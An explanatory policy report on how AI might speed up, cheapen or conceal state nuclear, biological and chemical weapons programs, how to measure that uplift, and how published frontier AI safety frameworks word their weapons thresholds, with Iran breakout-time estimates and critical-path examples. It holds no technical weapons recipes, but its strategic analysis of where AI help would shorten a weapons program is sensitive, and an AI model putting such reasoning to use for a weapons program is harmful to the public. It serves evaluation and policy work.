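# How AI Could Help State Weapons Programs Beyond Supplying Knowledge, and How to Measure It

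## What could AI change in a weapons program that already has experts?

A state weapons program is a government-run effort to develop and produce nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, with its own staff, budget and facilities. Nuclear weapons release energy from atomic nuclei. Biological weapons spread living organisms or poisons that organisms make, and chemical weapons harm people with toxic substances. Treaties ban biological and chemical weapons and bar most countries from having nuclear weapons, so a government that starts a program today almost always does so in secret.

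Much of the public debate about AI and these weapons concerns untrained people whom a chatbot might teach. A government, by contrast, can hire physicists, microbiologists and chemical engineers, pay them for years, and give them data that nobody outside has. Telling these experts what they already know would help very little, but AI might still help them finish sooner or spend less, or help in other ways that don't involve teaching.

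### What a program does

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025), a study sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, divides a weapons program into five stages. Research and development builds the knowledge and takes it to pilot scale. Acquisition brings in source materials, equipment and infrastructure. Production scales up from the pilot. Weaponization, which includes testing, turns the product into a usable weapon, and delivery provides a reliable way to get it to a target. A state has to master all five stages, and each needs different skills, so a program can do excellent research and still stall for years at a later stage.

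A weapons program's main obstacle depends on the weapon. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, published in 1993 by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), is an old but still useful comparison. For nuclear weapons, OTA considered fissile material (the enriched uranium or plutonium a weapon needs) the greatest single obstacle for most countries in terms of cost, resources and the risk of discovery. The cheapest open route to one bomb a year cost about $200 million in the prices of the time. A larger secret program could cost 10 to 50 times as much (Iraq spent many billions) and still fail.

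Biological programs appear inexpensive by comparison. Ordinary industry also uses the organisms, the microbiologists and most of the equipment, and OTA estimated that producing enough agent for a large arsenal would cost under $10 million. The main difficulty is keeping the agent potent through storage and dispersal. Low cost is also a poor guide to success. *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (Cross and Carus, 2025) found that most past programs never possessed effective weapons.

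Chemists who could work on chemical weapons are easy to find, and much of the equipment has civilian uses, but some production steps are difficult, and Iraq produced poor-quality nerve agent. A substantial military capability takes hundreds of tons of agent, which OTA estimated would cost tens of millions of dollars, and turning the agent into a working weapon takes several more steps.

Nuclear, chemical and biological programs also differ in how visible they are. Making fissile material gives outsiders their best chance of detecting a secret nuclear program, though Western intelligence missed a large part of Iraq's. Chemical and biological weapons work is hard to distinguish from civilian industry and research.

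In the 1980s and early 1990s, governments worried about exports of supercomputers. OTA judged that a first nuclear weapon did not require them, and that limiting their sale would matter little compared with limiting the technology for making fissile material. Supercomputers were powerful, but they helped with a stage that was not delaying programs. An AI system could likewise be very capable and still change a program little. The comparison is imperfect, because a supercomputer only calculates, while an AI system might assist at several stages.

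### Uplift is a comparison

Uplift is the difference between what an actor achieves with an AI system and what the same actor would achieve with the best means available without it. The baseline is the tools and staff a program would have without the system. If a program would need 60 months without the system and 54 months with it (invented numbers), the uplift is 6 months. If the system writes impressive software that the staff would have written in the same week anyway, the uplift is zero.

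Bajema and Zarka use "uplift" more narrowly, for help to novices, and speak of "raising the ceiling" when AI improves the work of skilled people. The broader meaning covers both, since the comparison is the same except for the baseline.

For a state, that baseline can be high, and it can include other AI. Bajema and Zarka point out that government agencies have used specialized predictive models for more than a decade, and that an advanced state can afford to build its own using data it has collected itself. Any estimate of what a new general-purpose model adds has to include those tools in the baseline. A poorer state would have a lower baseline. A model's uplift therefore depends on who is using it and when.

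Measures built for novices don't work well for experts, because they test whether the user can now do what an expert can, and a team of experts could already do that without AI. In an invented example, novices score 30 out of 100 on an exam without AI and 70 with it, while specialists go from 95 to 96. The specialists also need only two days for the work with AI, down from five. That saves them 60 percent of their time, but the result doesn't show it because the exam recorded only correct answers.

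Tests with novices can also understate how much a model would help experts. A model that mixes good advice with bad may be useless to a novice, who cannot tell them apart, but useful to a specialist, who can discard the bad advice. Several of the experts whom Bajema and Zarka interviewed said that an actor who needs AI to answer basic technical questions probably could not act on the answers. Results with novices, whether weak or strong, are therefore poor evidence of how much a state's experts would gain. This matters for any capability threshold (a level of AI capability at which a developer or regulator says that a model needs stronger protections) that is based on novice tests alone.

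Bajema and Zarka surveyed specialists and summed up their answers by calling AI "an accelerator, not an equaliser", with the greatest risk expected from actors who already have expertise and resources. The results are informed opinion rather than measurements. Most core questions drew between 17 and 53 answers, largely from the United States and allied countries, and the respondents were judging models from 2025 or earlier.

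The study's details also don't fit its headline neatly. In its tables of trends, AI has limited use for advanced nuclear states, which have already optimized their designs, and more for less experienced ones. In biology, AI most helps mid-level actors, such as scientists who lack weapons knowledge, and state programs that want novel agents. Differences in what programs can already do may explain these findings. Skilled people get more out of AI, but the most advanced programs have the least left to improve. Which effect is larger will vary from case to case, and research on the question is at an early stage. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) drew on five expert workshops to set out a research agenda.

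Human experts can also provide this kind of help. After the Soviet Union collapsed, OTA warned that veterans of the Soviet nuclear weapons program could significantly speed up another country's effort, primarily by steering it away from unworkable designs. Even a country that already had competent physicists would pursue fewer dead ends with their help, and an exam of its staff's knowledge would not measure that benefit.

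### Results, means and limits

AI could change five measurable results of a weapons program that already has experts. Each result is a dimension of uplift, and evaluators could measure these instead of asking "can they do it now?"

| Result | What would change | A possible unit |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How soon the program has a weapon | Months |
| Cost | What the program spends to get there | Money |
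| Output | How much it produces in a given period | Weapons or material per year |
| Concealment | How likely others are to discover it, and how early | Probability, or months of warning |
| Kind of weapon | Whether it can make something otherwise out of its reach | Often a yes-or-no judgment |

AI could bring about these results in two ways. It could do work for which the program lacks staff, or it could help the program procure materials and equipment. A government would want either kind of help only for the results it produces.

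Physical bottlenecks limit all of this, because materials, facilities and tests can hold a program back however good its analysis is. Bajema and Zarka stress that AI cannot itself produce weapons-usable uranium or plutonium, and that real experiments may not confirm promising simulation results.

Published accounts often mix the categories. Bajema and Zarka, for example, write that AI combined with robotics and 3D printing might help nuclear programs overcome tacit-knowledge barriers, shorten timelines and avoid detection. Tacit knowledge is skill that people acquire by practice and find hard to pass on in writing. The list is fine as a description of the risk, but adding up its items could count the same effect twice, because overcoming a skills gap is one way to shorten a timeline.

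An example with invented numbers illustrates the problem. A program has twenty engineers on a task that takes 120 person-months, so they need six months. Each engineer costs $10,000 a month. Now an AI system, assumed to be free for simplicity, does the work of ten of them.

- The program dismisses ten engineers. The task still takes six months, and the program saves $600,000 in salaries.
- The program keeps all twenty, on permanent contracts. It now has the capacity of thirty, finishes in four months, and saves two months but no money.
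- The program keeps all twenty, but the next stage cannot begin until a machine arrives at the end of month six. The engineers finish early and wait. The program as a whole saves neither time nor money.

AI replaces ten engineers in all three cases, but the benefit is $600,000 in the first, two months in the second, and nothing in the third. An analyst who listed both the ten engineers and the $600,000 as benefits in the first case would count the same gain twice, and listing the ten engineers in the third case would record a gain that didn't exist.

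The means still deserve study, partly because they are easier to observe. A researcher can test whether a model does an engineer's task, but nobody outside a secret program can watch it finish two months early. Inferring an earlier finish from such a test requires an argument about how the program used the freed staff and what else it was waiting for. The five results can also overlap. A program that finishes sooner may cost less for that reason, so any rule for combining the results has to account for the overlap.

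### How few programs there have been

There are few historical cases from which to estimate the sizes of these effects. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) counts 31 countries that have at least explored a nuclear weapons program since the late 1930s and early 1940s. Seventeen launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. These figures depend on definitions. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which builds on Bleek's data, does not class Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as possessors, because they never had operational control of the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

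Cross and Carus count only about two dozen countries that have had organized biological weapons programs since the start of the twentieth century. The number active at once peaked in the late 1970s at no more than ten. Most programs had fewer than 100 staff, but the Soviet one employed tens of thousands and lasted more than six decades, so an average would not describe any actual program. As of April 2025, the US government judged that Russia and North Korea had offensive programs, that Iran still intended to pursue offensive research, and that some Chinese activities raised concerns.

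The chemical figures instead count what states declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation lists eight states that declared stockpiles: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. *Destruction*, a page from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), gives a total of 97 production facilities declared by 14 states, so at least six of those states declared a facility but no stockpile. These counts leave out countries that never joined, including Egypt, Israel and North Korea, and anything a member withheld, as Syria did.

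Outsiders have also badly misjudged which states had weapons programs and how extensive those programs were. Poor Toulabi (2021), in *The Myth of the Poor Man's Atomic Bomb*, notes that Libya's long-suspected biological program turned out not to exist, and that Iraq had ended its chemical, biological and nuclear programs about a decade before they were used to justify the 2003 invasion. Cross and Carus give examples of underestimates. Western governments seem to have had no idea of the extent of Japan's biological program in the Second World War, and US intelligence grossly underestimated the Soviet one.

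Cross and Carus attribute the small number of biological weapons programs more to the weapons' limited military usefulness and widespread revulsion than to technical difficulty. They note that the number of programs did not rise as the life sciences advanced. If they are right, AI could make the work much easier without leading any new government to start a program. They do allow that capabilities, even potential ones, can shape what leaders want, so capability and intent are not fully independent. Uplift covers only what changes for a government that is already trying to build a weapon.

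Past weapons programs can provide baselines, such as how many people they employed, how long they ran and where they stalled. But they can provide hardly any cases of uplift from AI because, as Bajema and Zarka note, there are few historical examples of states using AI in such work.

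## Which of these effects do published AI thresholds name?

AI developers publish their capability thresholds in safety frameworks, documents that explain how a company will manage severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the twelve that companies had published by then. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* traces parts of the frontier AI rules in California, New York and the European Union back to them. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its Code of Practice, and signatories must send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. The wording of a threshold can therefore have legal consequences.

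Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has rewritten its threshold for expert teams twice since 2025. Of the five results that AI could change (time, cost, output, concealment and the kind of weapon), the 2025 wording named time and the kind of weapon, but the current wording names only the kind of weapon.

### Anthropic's 2025 threshold for state programs

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect on 31 March 2025, had two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. CBRN-3 concerned people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree. CBRN-4 was new and concerned "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)". A model would reach CBRN-4 if it substantially improved such a program's ability to develop weapons. Anthropic's examples were designing novel weapons, substantially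 accelerating existing processes, and dramatically reducing technical barriers.

Anthropic's examples include novel design, which changes the kind of weapon produced, and acceleration, which shortens the work. Its example of a lower technical barrier describes a way to achieve a result rather than a result itself. Anthropic did not mention cost, output or concealment, but it introduced its examples with "such as", so the threshold could still cover them.

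Anthropic also gave a much narrower working definition. A model would reach CBRN-4 if it enabled a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approximate "a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". This definition covered only biology, and it compared what the two teams could do, not how long they would take. A model that brought a nuclear program forward by two years would have fitted the general wording but not the working definition.

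### How the wording changed in 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a complete rewrite, took effect on 24 February 2026. Its weapons thresholds covered only chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic removed state programs from the wording and instead gave "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" as the example of a user. A model would reach the upper threshold if it could significantly help such a team create or obtain, and then deploy, weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. Anthropic no longer mentioned acceleration there.

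The current wording dates from version 3.3, of 26 May 2026. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its update log that the revision was meant to "better track the threat model of concern". A threat model is an account of who might cause harm and how. Version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, did not change this threshold.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing novel chemical and biological weapons. With the model, a well-resourced team could do all the work from designing an agent to deploying it. Without the model, the team would have to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Four footnotes make this more precise:

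- The weapons are those that could cause events as bad as COVID-19 or worse. This is a lower bar than "far beyond" COVID-19 in version 3.0.
- The team might have millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from leading international programs. Anthropic wants to cover teams that are realistic for real-world threat actors.
- The "small number" of specialists could be in the hundreds.
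- "Without the model" means, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

In Anthropic's threshold, replacing a specialist is a means, and the result is a novel weapon. The threshold concerns what the model can do, so a model that could replace the specialist would cross it even if its user already employed one. A model that could only halve the time the specialist's team needed would not cross it, although a state program might greatly value the months saved.

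The comparison with 2023 also matters because uplift ordinarily means improvement over the best means available now. A hypothetical team might need 20 months for a task with the tools of 2023, 12 months with the best rival model now on sale, and 11 months with a new model. The new model saves nine months compared with 2023 but only one month compared with its rival. A fixed baseline year captures the total effect of small gains that would each look unimportant if every model were compared only with its predecessor. In 2025 Anthropic gave a related reason for using 2023 in CBRN-3. It wanted to understand how much risk the current generation of models was creating, though it conceded that the comparison is hard to make in practice. The one-month figure is still more useful for judging what a single additional release would change.

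The consequences of crossing the threshold have changed too. In 2025 Anthropic expected CBRN-4 to require stricter protections, which it had not yet defined. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. It recommends that the whole industry make protections strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat them or misuse a stolen model, but it does not commit to meeting that standard alone.

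### Acceleration has a threshold of its own

Acceleration still appears in version 3.4, in a separate threshold for automated research. This threshold covers AI systems that could fully automate or "dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic's examples of such fields are weapons development, energy, robotics and AI itself. "Weapons development" isn't limited to chemical and biological weapons, so faster nuclear weapons research could count under this threshold, although the weapons thresholds don't cover it.

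For now, however, Anthropic evaluates only AI research. It argues that AI systems are probably strongest in this field, that their abilities are easier to assess there, and that faster AI research could quickly bring on the other threats. These are sensible reasons to start with AI research. But the results may not carry over to weapons programs, because AI researchers work mostly on computers, while weapons programs face physical bottlenecks.

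Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It would also consider the threshold met if AI progress reached double its normal rate, automation was plausibly the main cause, and further acceleration was likely if the trend continued.

At a doubled rate, one year brings as much progress as two years normally would. Because progress multiplies from year to year, doubling the rate squares the annual gain. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. One year at the doubled rate would therefore have to bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

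Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this, because their work is only one input. In the same example, suppose that researchers who were twice as productive made two years' worth of algorithmic progress in one year. Algorithms would become nine times as efficient instead of three times. If the company could still only triple its computing power, the total gain would be 9 × 3 = 27, or a year and a half of normal progress. Diminishing returns to research would reduce the gain further. Version 3.0 referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could be read as doubling either progress or productivity. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress.

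Version 3.4 adds a condition on what counts as normal. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three model generations. Anthropic says the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate stayed constant or slowed for other reasons, because that trend might continue. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a process in which AI rapidly improves AI, and it acknowledges that this has been difficult to define.

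That rule may suit its purpose, but it does not measure uplift, and applying it to a weapons program could hide a large effect. Suppose, using invented numbers, new sanctions would lengthen a program from six years to ten, and AI brings it back to six. The uplift is four years, even though the program is moving no faster than before the sanctions.

### What Anthropic names and what it leaves out

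The table compares Anthropic's thresholds for well-resourced teams with the five results and with two ways AI could produce them. A dash marks an effect that Anthropic does not name.

| Effect | State programs (version 2.1, 2025) | Novel weapons (version 3.0, February 2026) | Novel weapons (version 3.4, July 2026) | Automated research (version 3.4, July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Faster existing processes | – | – | Dramatic acceleration, evaluated only for AI research |
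| Cost | – | – | – | Only the cost of using AI in place of Anthropic's researchers |
| Output | – | – | – | – |
| Concealment | – | – | – | – |
| Kind of weapon | Novel design | Damage far beyond COVID-19 | Novel weapons, damage like COVID-19 or worse | – |
| Means: expertise | Lower technical barriers | Help for expert-backed teams | Replaces world-leading specialists | Automates large research teams |
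| Means: procurement | – | "Obtain" a weapon | – | – |

None of the thresholds names output or concealment. The entry for procurement is based only on the word "obtain", which refers to the weapon itself, not the equipment or materials for making one. Anthropic uses the same word in its threshold for people with basic technical training. Anthropic might still consider an effect marked with a dash, since "significantly help" in version 3.0 could include a cheaper or better-hidden route to a weapon. But an evaluator who worked only from the published wording would have no reason to test for either.

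### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI has also narrowed its categories. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* grouped nuclear and radiological threats with chemical and biological ones, and rated the risk from low to critical. Version 2 (2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so nuclear weapons no longer fall under any tracked category.

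OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry concerns novices whom a model enables to create biological or chemical threats. ailabwatch objects in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that this could mean 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. Even if OpenAI specified a share, a threshold for novices would be a poor guide to what a government's experts would gain. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a model at the next level, Critical, as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This threshold covers work a model can do without staff, but any saving of time or money would have to be inferred.

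In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document that relates its practices to California's law and the EU code, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026). It is now revising that framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. OpenAI was still applying the Critical level in September, and OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) later grouped its tests under the same three categories.

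The passages that Stelling and colleagues quote from the other frameworks show that the companies approach the problem differently. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework referred to scientific protocols with both civilian and military uses and to a self-replicating CBRN agent. Version 3.0 refers to "uplift in reference scenarios", which could cover any of the five results, depending on which scenarios the company chooses.

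Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a threat scenario. On a plain reading, this excludes a model that only helps a program build a weapon sooner than it would have anyway. Meta also notes that cost may become less of a barrier to misuse over time, but it describes this as a changing condition and sets no threshold for it.

xAI names five steps in the development of a biological or chemical weapon, which Stelling and colleagues consider the best published example of its kind. It also gives a number for the harm it wants to prevent: more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. A secret program could build a large arsenal without causing a single death until someone used it, so a count of deaths says nothing about how far AI had advanced the program.

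### Why the thresholds have so few numbers

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On quantitative thresholds, eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less. Most used terms such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. The scores involve judgment, and a company may define its thresholds more precisely internally than in public, but outsiders cannot check whether a model has crossed a threshold that the company has not publicly defined.

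Stelling and colleagues quote few figures for speed, and those concern AI research. OpenAI's self-improvement threshold includes a generation's worth of model improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of substantial acceleration, but version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates". Anthropic's footnotes on weapons also contain figures, such as millions of dollars and hundreds of specialists, but these describe the team and the people it would otherwise need. They don't specify how much the model must improve the team's chances of success.

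Developers' reasons for flexible wording include uncertainty about tests, secrecy and competition. Anthropic replaced fixed tests in 2024, arguing that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or prove too cautious, and that its most accurate tests change often. In 2025 it said it was uncertain how to choose a specific CBRN threshold and instead kept a confidential list of worrying capabilities, which it planned to share with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In 2026 it said it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Stelling and colleagues cite the Forum's concern that a fixed threshold could put a company at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker protections.

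Some of these reasons are persuasive. Nobody has good data on how many months a model would save a secret weapons program, so a precise figure could mislead readers about how much is known. But uncertainty about the size of an effect is a weak reason for not naming it. A developer could state that it will look for earlier completion, higher output or better concealment while admitting that it does not yet know how much of each should trigger stronger protections.

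## How much sooner could a state have a weapon?

Before Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, official estimates of how long Iran would need for a nuclear weapon ran from one week to three years. Officials disagreed about the evidence, but they were also timing different things:

- Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one nuclear weapon, once it decides to. General Michael Kurilla, the head of US Central Command, testified that Iran could do this in one week, CBS News reported.
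- Time to a usable device also includes turning that material into something that explodes. US intelligence agencies expected Iran to need three to six months for both, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters story from May 2026.
- Time to a deliverable arsenal also includes missiles or aircraft to carry the weapons, and more than one weapon. Lillis and Cohen (2025), in *Israel says Iran was racing toward a bomb*, reported a US assessment that Iran was up to three years from producing even one weapon and delivering it to a target.

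Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days, while US analysts expected a deliverable weapon to take at least three months. *Disruption or Dismantlement*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the gap partly to the difference between the two kinds of weapon. But estimates vary even for the same kind of weapon. In a fact-check for PolitiFact, Sherman (2025) found that experts' predictions for a launch-ready bomb ranged from months to two years.

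AI could shorten one of these times without affecting the others. Help with warhead design would not change breakout time, and help with running an enrichment plant would not get a missile ready sooner. A claim that AI saves a program six months therefore means little unless we know what the program would finish six months earlier.

### Why policy has focused on breakout time

A warning is useful only if detection and response together take less time than the state needs to finish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state needs twelve months to make its fissile material. Inspectors would notice after two months, and other governments would need six more to agree on a response and carry it out. That leaves four months to spare. If the state finished in seven months instead, the same response would come a month too late.

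Breakout time suits this kind of planning because outsiders are more likely to notice a state producing fissile material than working on the later stages, which it can carry out in small laboratories (Allison and Herzog, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*). Monitoring has therefore long focused on the material.

Diplomats also used breakout time as an unclassified proxy for Iran's weapons capability in the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress. A State Department official called the measure "a useful metric to help quantify" what the United States wanted from the talks.

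The proxy left out something important, however. The estimate covered only the facilities that Iran had declared, and the US government thought Iran more likely to use secret ones. (Neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence of secret production.)

Detection can also become slower. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran after the June 2025 strikes. Five months later, the agency said its verification of Iran's enriched uranium was "long overdue" by the usual safeguards standards, as PBS reported in *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Before the strikes, a five-month gap would have been about twenty times Iran's breakout time. The gap was less dangerous afterwards because the strikes had destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants known to be operating.

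How long governments need to respond depends on the response they choose. In November 2026, CBS News' *U.S. and Israel considering new assault on Iran, sources say* reported that US forces could begin a new attack within two to four days of an order, whereas months of indirect talks had failed to produce a ceasefire. Israel National News' *Israeli Assessment* reported that Israel's defense establishment believed it could still act several months later but warned that events could shorten that period. If AI took two months off a program, governments might still have plenty of time for air strikes but too little for a negotiated settlement.

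### Official estimates for Iran, 2015 to 2026

The table gives US government estimates, except for the breakout figures after the June 2025 strikes, which are CSIS's own scenarios. "Weaponization" here means every step needed for a weapon other than producing the fissile material.

| When | Fissile material for one weapon | A weapon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015, with the nuclear deal in force | At least 1 year | About 1 year | Congressional Research Service |
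| March and April 2022 | As little as 1 week | About 1 year for weaponization | Congressional Research Service |
| March 2023 | – | Several months | Congressional Research Service |
| Just before the June 2025 strikes | Probably less than 1 week | 3 to 6 months | Congressional Research Service; Miami Herald |
| After the June 2025 strikes | 1 to 3 months with the enriched stockpile, at least 6 to 12 without it | About 9 to 12 months | CSIS; Miami Herald |
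| May 2026, after two months of renewed war | – | Unchanged | Miami Herald |

Between 2015 and 2022, Iran's breakout time fell from a year to about a week, while the estimate for weaponization stayed at about a year. In 2015, US analysts assumed that Iran could make the fissile material and work on weaponization at the same time, so the slower task would determine when it had a weapon. On that assumption, the shorter breakout time did not bring a finished weapon any closer, but it removed most of the warning that monitoring fissile material could give.

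By 2022, AI could have taken at most a week off Iran's breakout time. It could have saved more time on weaponization. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service that the one-year estimate took account of "assessed knowledge gaps" and the fastest reasonable way to overcome them. An AI system might help fill such gaps, although some of what Iran lacked may have been practical experience, which is harder to get from a computer.

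Later estimates of the time Iran needed to build a weapon were shorter, but it is hard to tell how much Iran had progressed. In 2023 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, estimated "several months" but did not explain his assumptions. The Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) estimates that, before the strikes, Iran could have produced material for several bombs within a week and warheads probably within six months, which is close to the official figures.

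The June 2025 strikes added about six months to the US estimate of how long Iran would need to build a weapon. The renewed attacks that began on 28 February 2026 had added nothing by May, even though Israel hit several significant nuclear facilities. Sources quoted in the Miami Herald said this was partly because the campaign concentrated on conventional military targets. Iran also still appeared to have its highly enriched uranium, probably deep underground. The IAEA estimated this would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

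The 2026 campaign did more damage to Iran's means of delivery. The White House said it had "razed" Iran's ballistic missile arsenal and production capacity. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency judged in April that Iran still had thousands of missiles and attack drones, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Military Operations Against Iran’s Missile and Nuclear Programs*. By November, Israel's government was worried about how quickly Iran was rebuilding its missile factories, CBS News reported.

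Some analysts think the strikes set Iran back much further. The Algemeiner's *US, Israel Cripple Iran's Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (2026) describes an analysis of satellite imagery that gives Iran a low chance of completing weaponization even within one to two years. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, told Reuters that although knowledge can't be bombed, "know-how certainly can be destroyed." He said Israel's killing of Iranian scientists had made it much less certain that Iran could build a bomb that worked as intended.

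These views conflict less than they seem to. A program's fastest plausible route could take nine months even if the program would probably fail to finish within two years. AI could also raise the chance of success considerably without changing the fastest route. Anyone estimating how AI changes a timeline should therefore specify whether they mean the fastest route, the most likely one, or the chance of finishing by a given date.

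By October 2026, the Congressional Research Service had described Iran's current weaponization timeline as unclear. All the estimates also start from a decision to build a weapon, and AI cannot shorten a delay that a government has chosen. US intelligence agencies believe Iran halted its weapons program in 2003, and in 2025 they still assessed that its leader had not restarted it.

### When saving time on a task saves no time overall

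Project managers call the longest chain of dependent tasks the critical path, because it determines how long the project takes. Any other task has float, the amount of time it can slip without delaying the project.

Consider an invented weapons program with two branches that start together. Designing the weapon takes 24 months. On the other branch, building a plant takes 36 months and producing the material takes another 18, for a total of 54. Final assembly and testing take 6 months and cannot start until both branches are complete. The program therefore takes:

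max(24, 36 + 18) + 6 = 60 months

The design will be ready 30 months before the material. If an AI system halves the design time, the design will be ready 42 months before the material, but the program will still take 60 months because it has to wait for the material.

Now suppose that 12 of the 36 months for the plant are engineering analysis, which nobody can do during construction. If an AI system doubles the speed of that analysis, the plant starts running 6 months earlier and the program finishes in 54 months instead of 60, a saving of only 10 percent.

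| What AI speeds up | Design | Plant and production | Whole program | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 24 | 54 | 60 | – |
| Design, by half | 12 | 54 | 60 | 0 |
| Engineering analysis for the plant, by half | 24 | 48 | 54 | 6 |
| Both | 12 | 48 | 54 | 6 |

The program would have its weapon 6 months sooner, but an evaluator who tested the AI system only on design work would find a saving of 12 months, and one who added the savings from both tasks would find 18.

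How much time AI saves depends on where the state starts. Allison and Herzog describe a strategy called hedging, in which a state develops advanced nuclear technology under a civilian program and puts off the decision to build weapons. If the invented state already had a working plant, it would need only 18 months to produce the material. Design would then take longer, at 24 months, and the whole program would take 30 months. Halving the design time would cut the total to 24 months, because producing the material would then take longer than design. The same AI help that would save no time for a state starting from scratch would save a hedging state 6 months, a fifth of its remaining time.

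The 2022 estimates for Iran are similar, with a week to produce the material and a year for everything else. The timeline after the 2025 strikes is less clear. Weaponization might still take longer than producing the material if Iran could reach its stockpile. If it could not, producing the material might take at least as long as the rest of the work, and faster weaponization alone might save little time.

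Float can also hide a benefit, because tasks overrun. Suppose the design team in the original 60-month program gets stuck and needs 60 months instead of 24, so the program takes 66 months. If AI halved the design time to 30 months, the program would finish on time. The saving is 6 months, but only if the design goes badly wrong. With a one-in-five chance of such a setback, the average saving would be 1.2 months, but an evaluator who looked only at the original schedule would report no saving.

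### Research on delaying a nuclear program

Operations researchers have used the same reasoning to study how outsiders could slow a program down. *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2009) models a contest between a "proliferator" that wants to complete a first small batch of weapons as soon as possible and an "interdictor" with limited resources that wants to delay this for as long as possible.

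The interdictor moves first, choosing which tasks to delay. The proliferator sees these choices and rearranges its plans to finish as early as it still can. The model searches for the set of actions that delays the project longest, even after the proliferator's best adjustment. Mathematicians call this a max-min problem because one side maximizes the finishing time that the other is trying to minimize. Ordinary software solved it within a few minutes on a personal computer.

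Brown and colleagues applied the model to a published case study with three alternative ways of enriching uranium, and varied how much effort the interdictor could make. One task was a weak point at every level of effort, and the proliferator could not avoid it by switching technology because all three methods required it.

This model was of a hypothetical project, and its results depend on the task lengths the researchers gave it. It still suggests a better way to study AI than timing tasks one by one. An analyst could recalculate the finishing date after shortening the tasks that AI seems able to speed up, instead of lengthening those an opponent might delay.

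The analyst would also have to account for the program adjusting its plans. Managers who saw the designers finishing early might move some of them to the plant's engineering problems, so AI could save more time overall than a fixed schedule would imply. Other governments can adjust too, and might concentrate on delaying the tasks that AI does not help with.

Giving each task a fixed length is another simplification. *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks* builds on this kind of model by making the length of the project uncertain. (PERT is a method for planning projects when tasks may take more or less time than expected.) In one version, the interdictor commits to a plan in advance, and in another, the interdictor adapts the plan as the project unfolds. Random task lengths matter here because some of AI's benefit comes from avoiding overruns, as in the example of the stuck design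 team.

### Biological and chemical programs

Breakout time has no close equivalent for biological weapons, because no single scarce material delays every program. A biological program can use much of what ordinary industry uses, so it may not have a long period of plant construction during which research can proceed slowly without delaying the program. More of the research would then be on the critical path, and faster research could shorten the program by a larger share.

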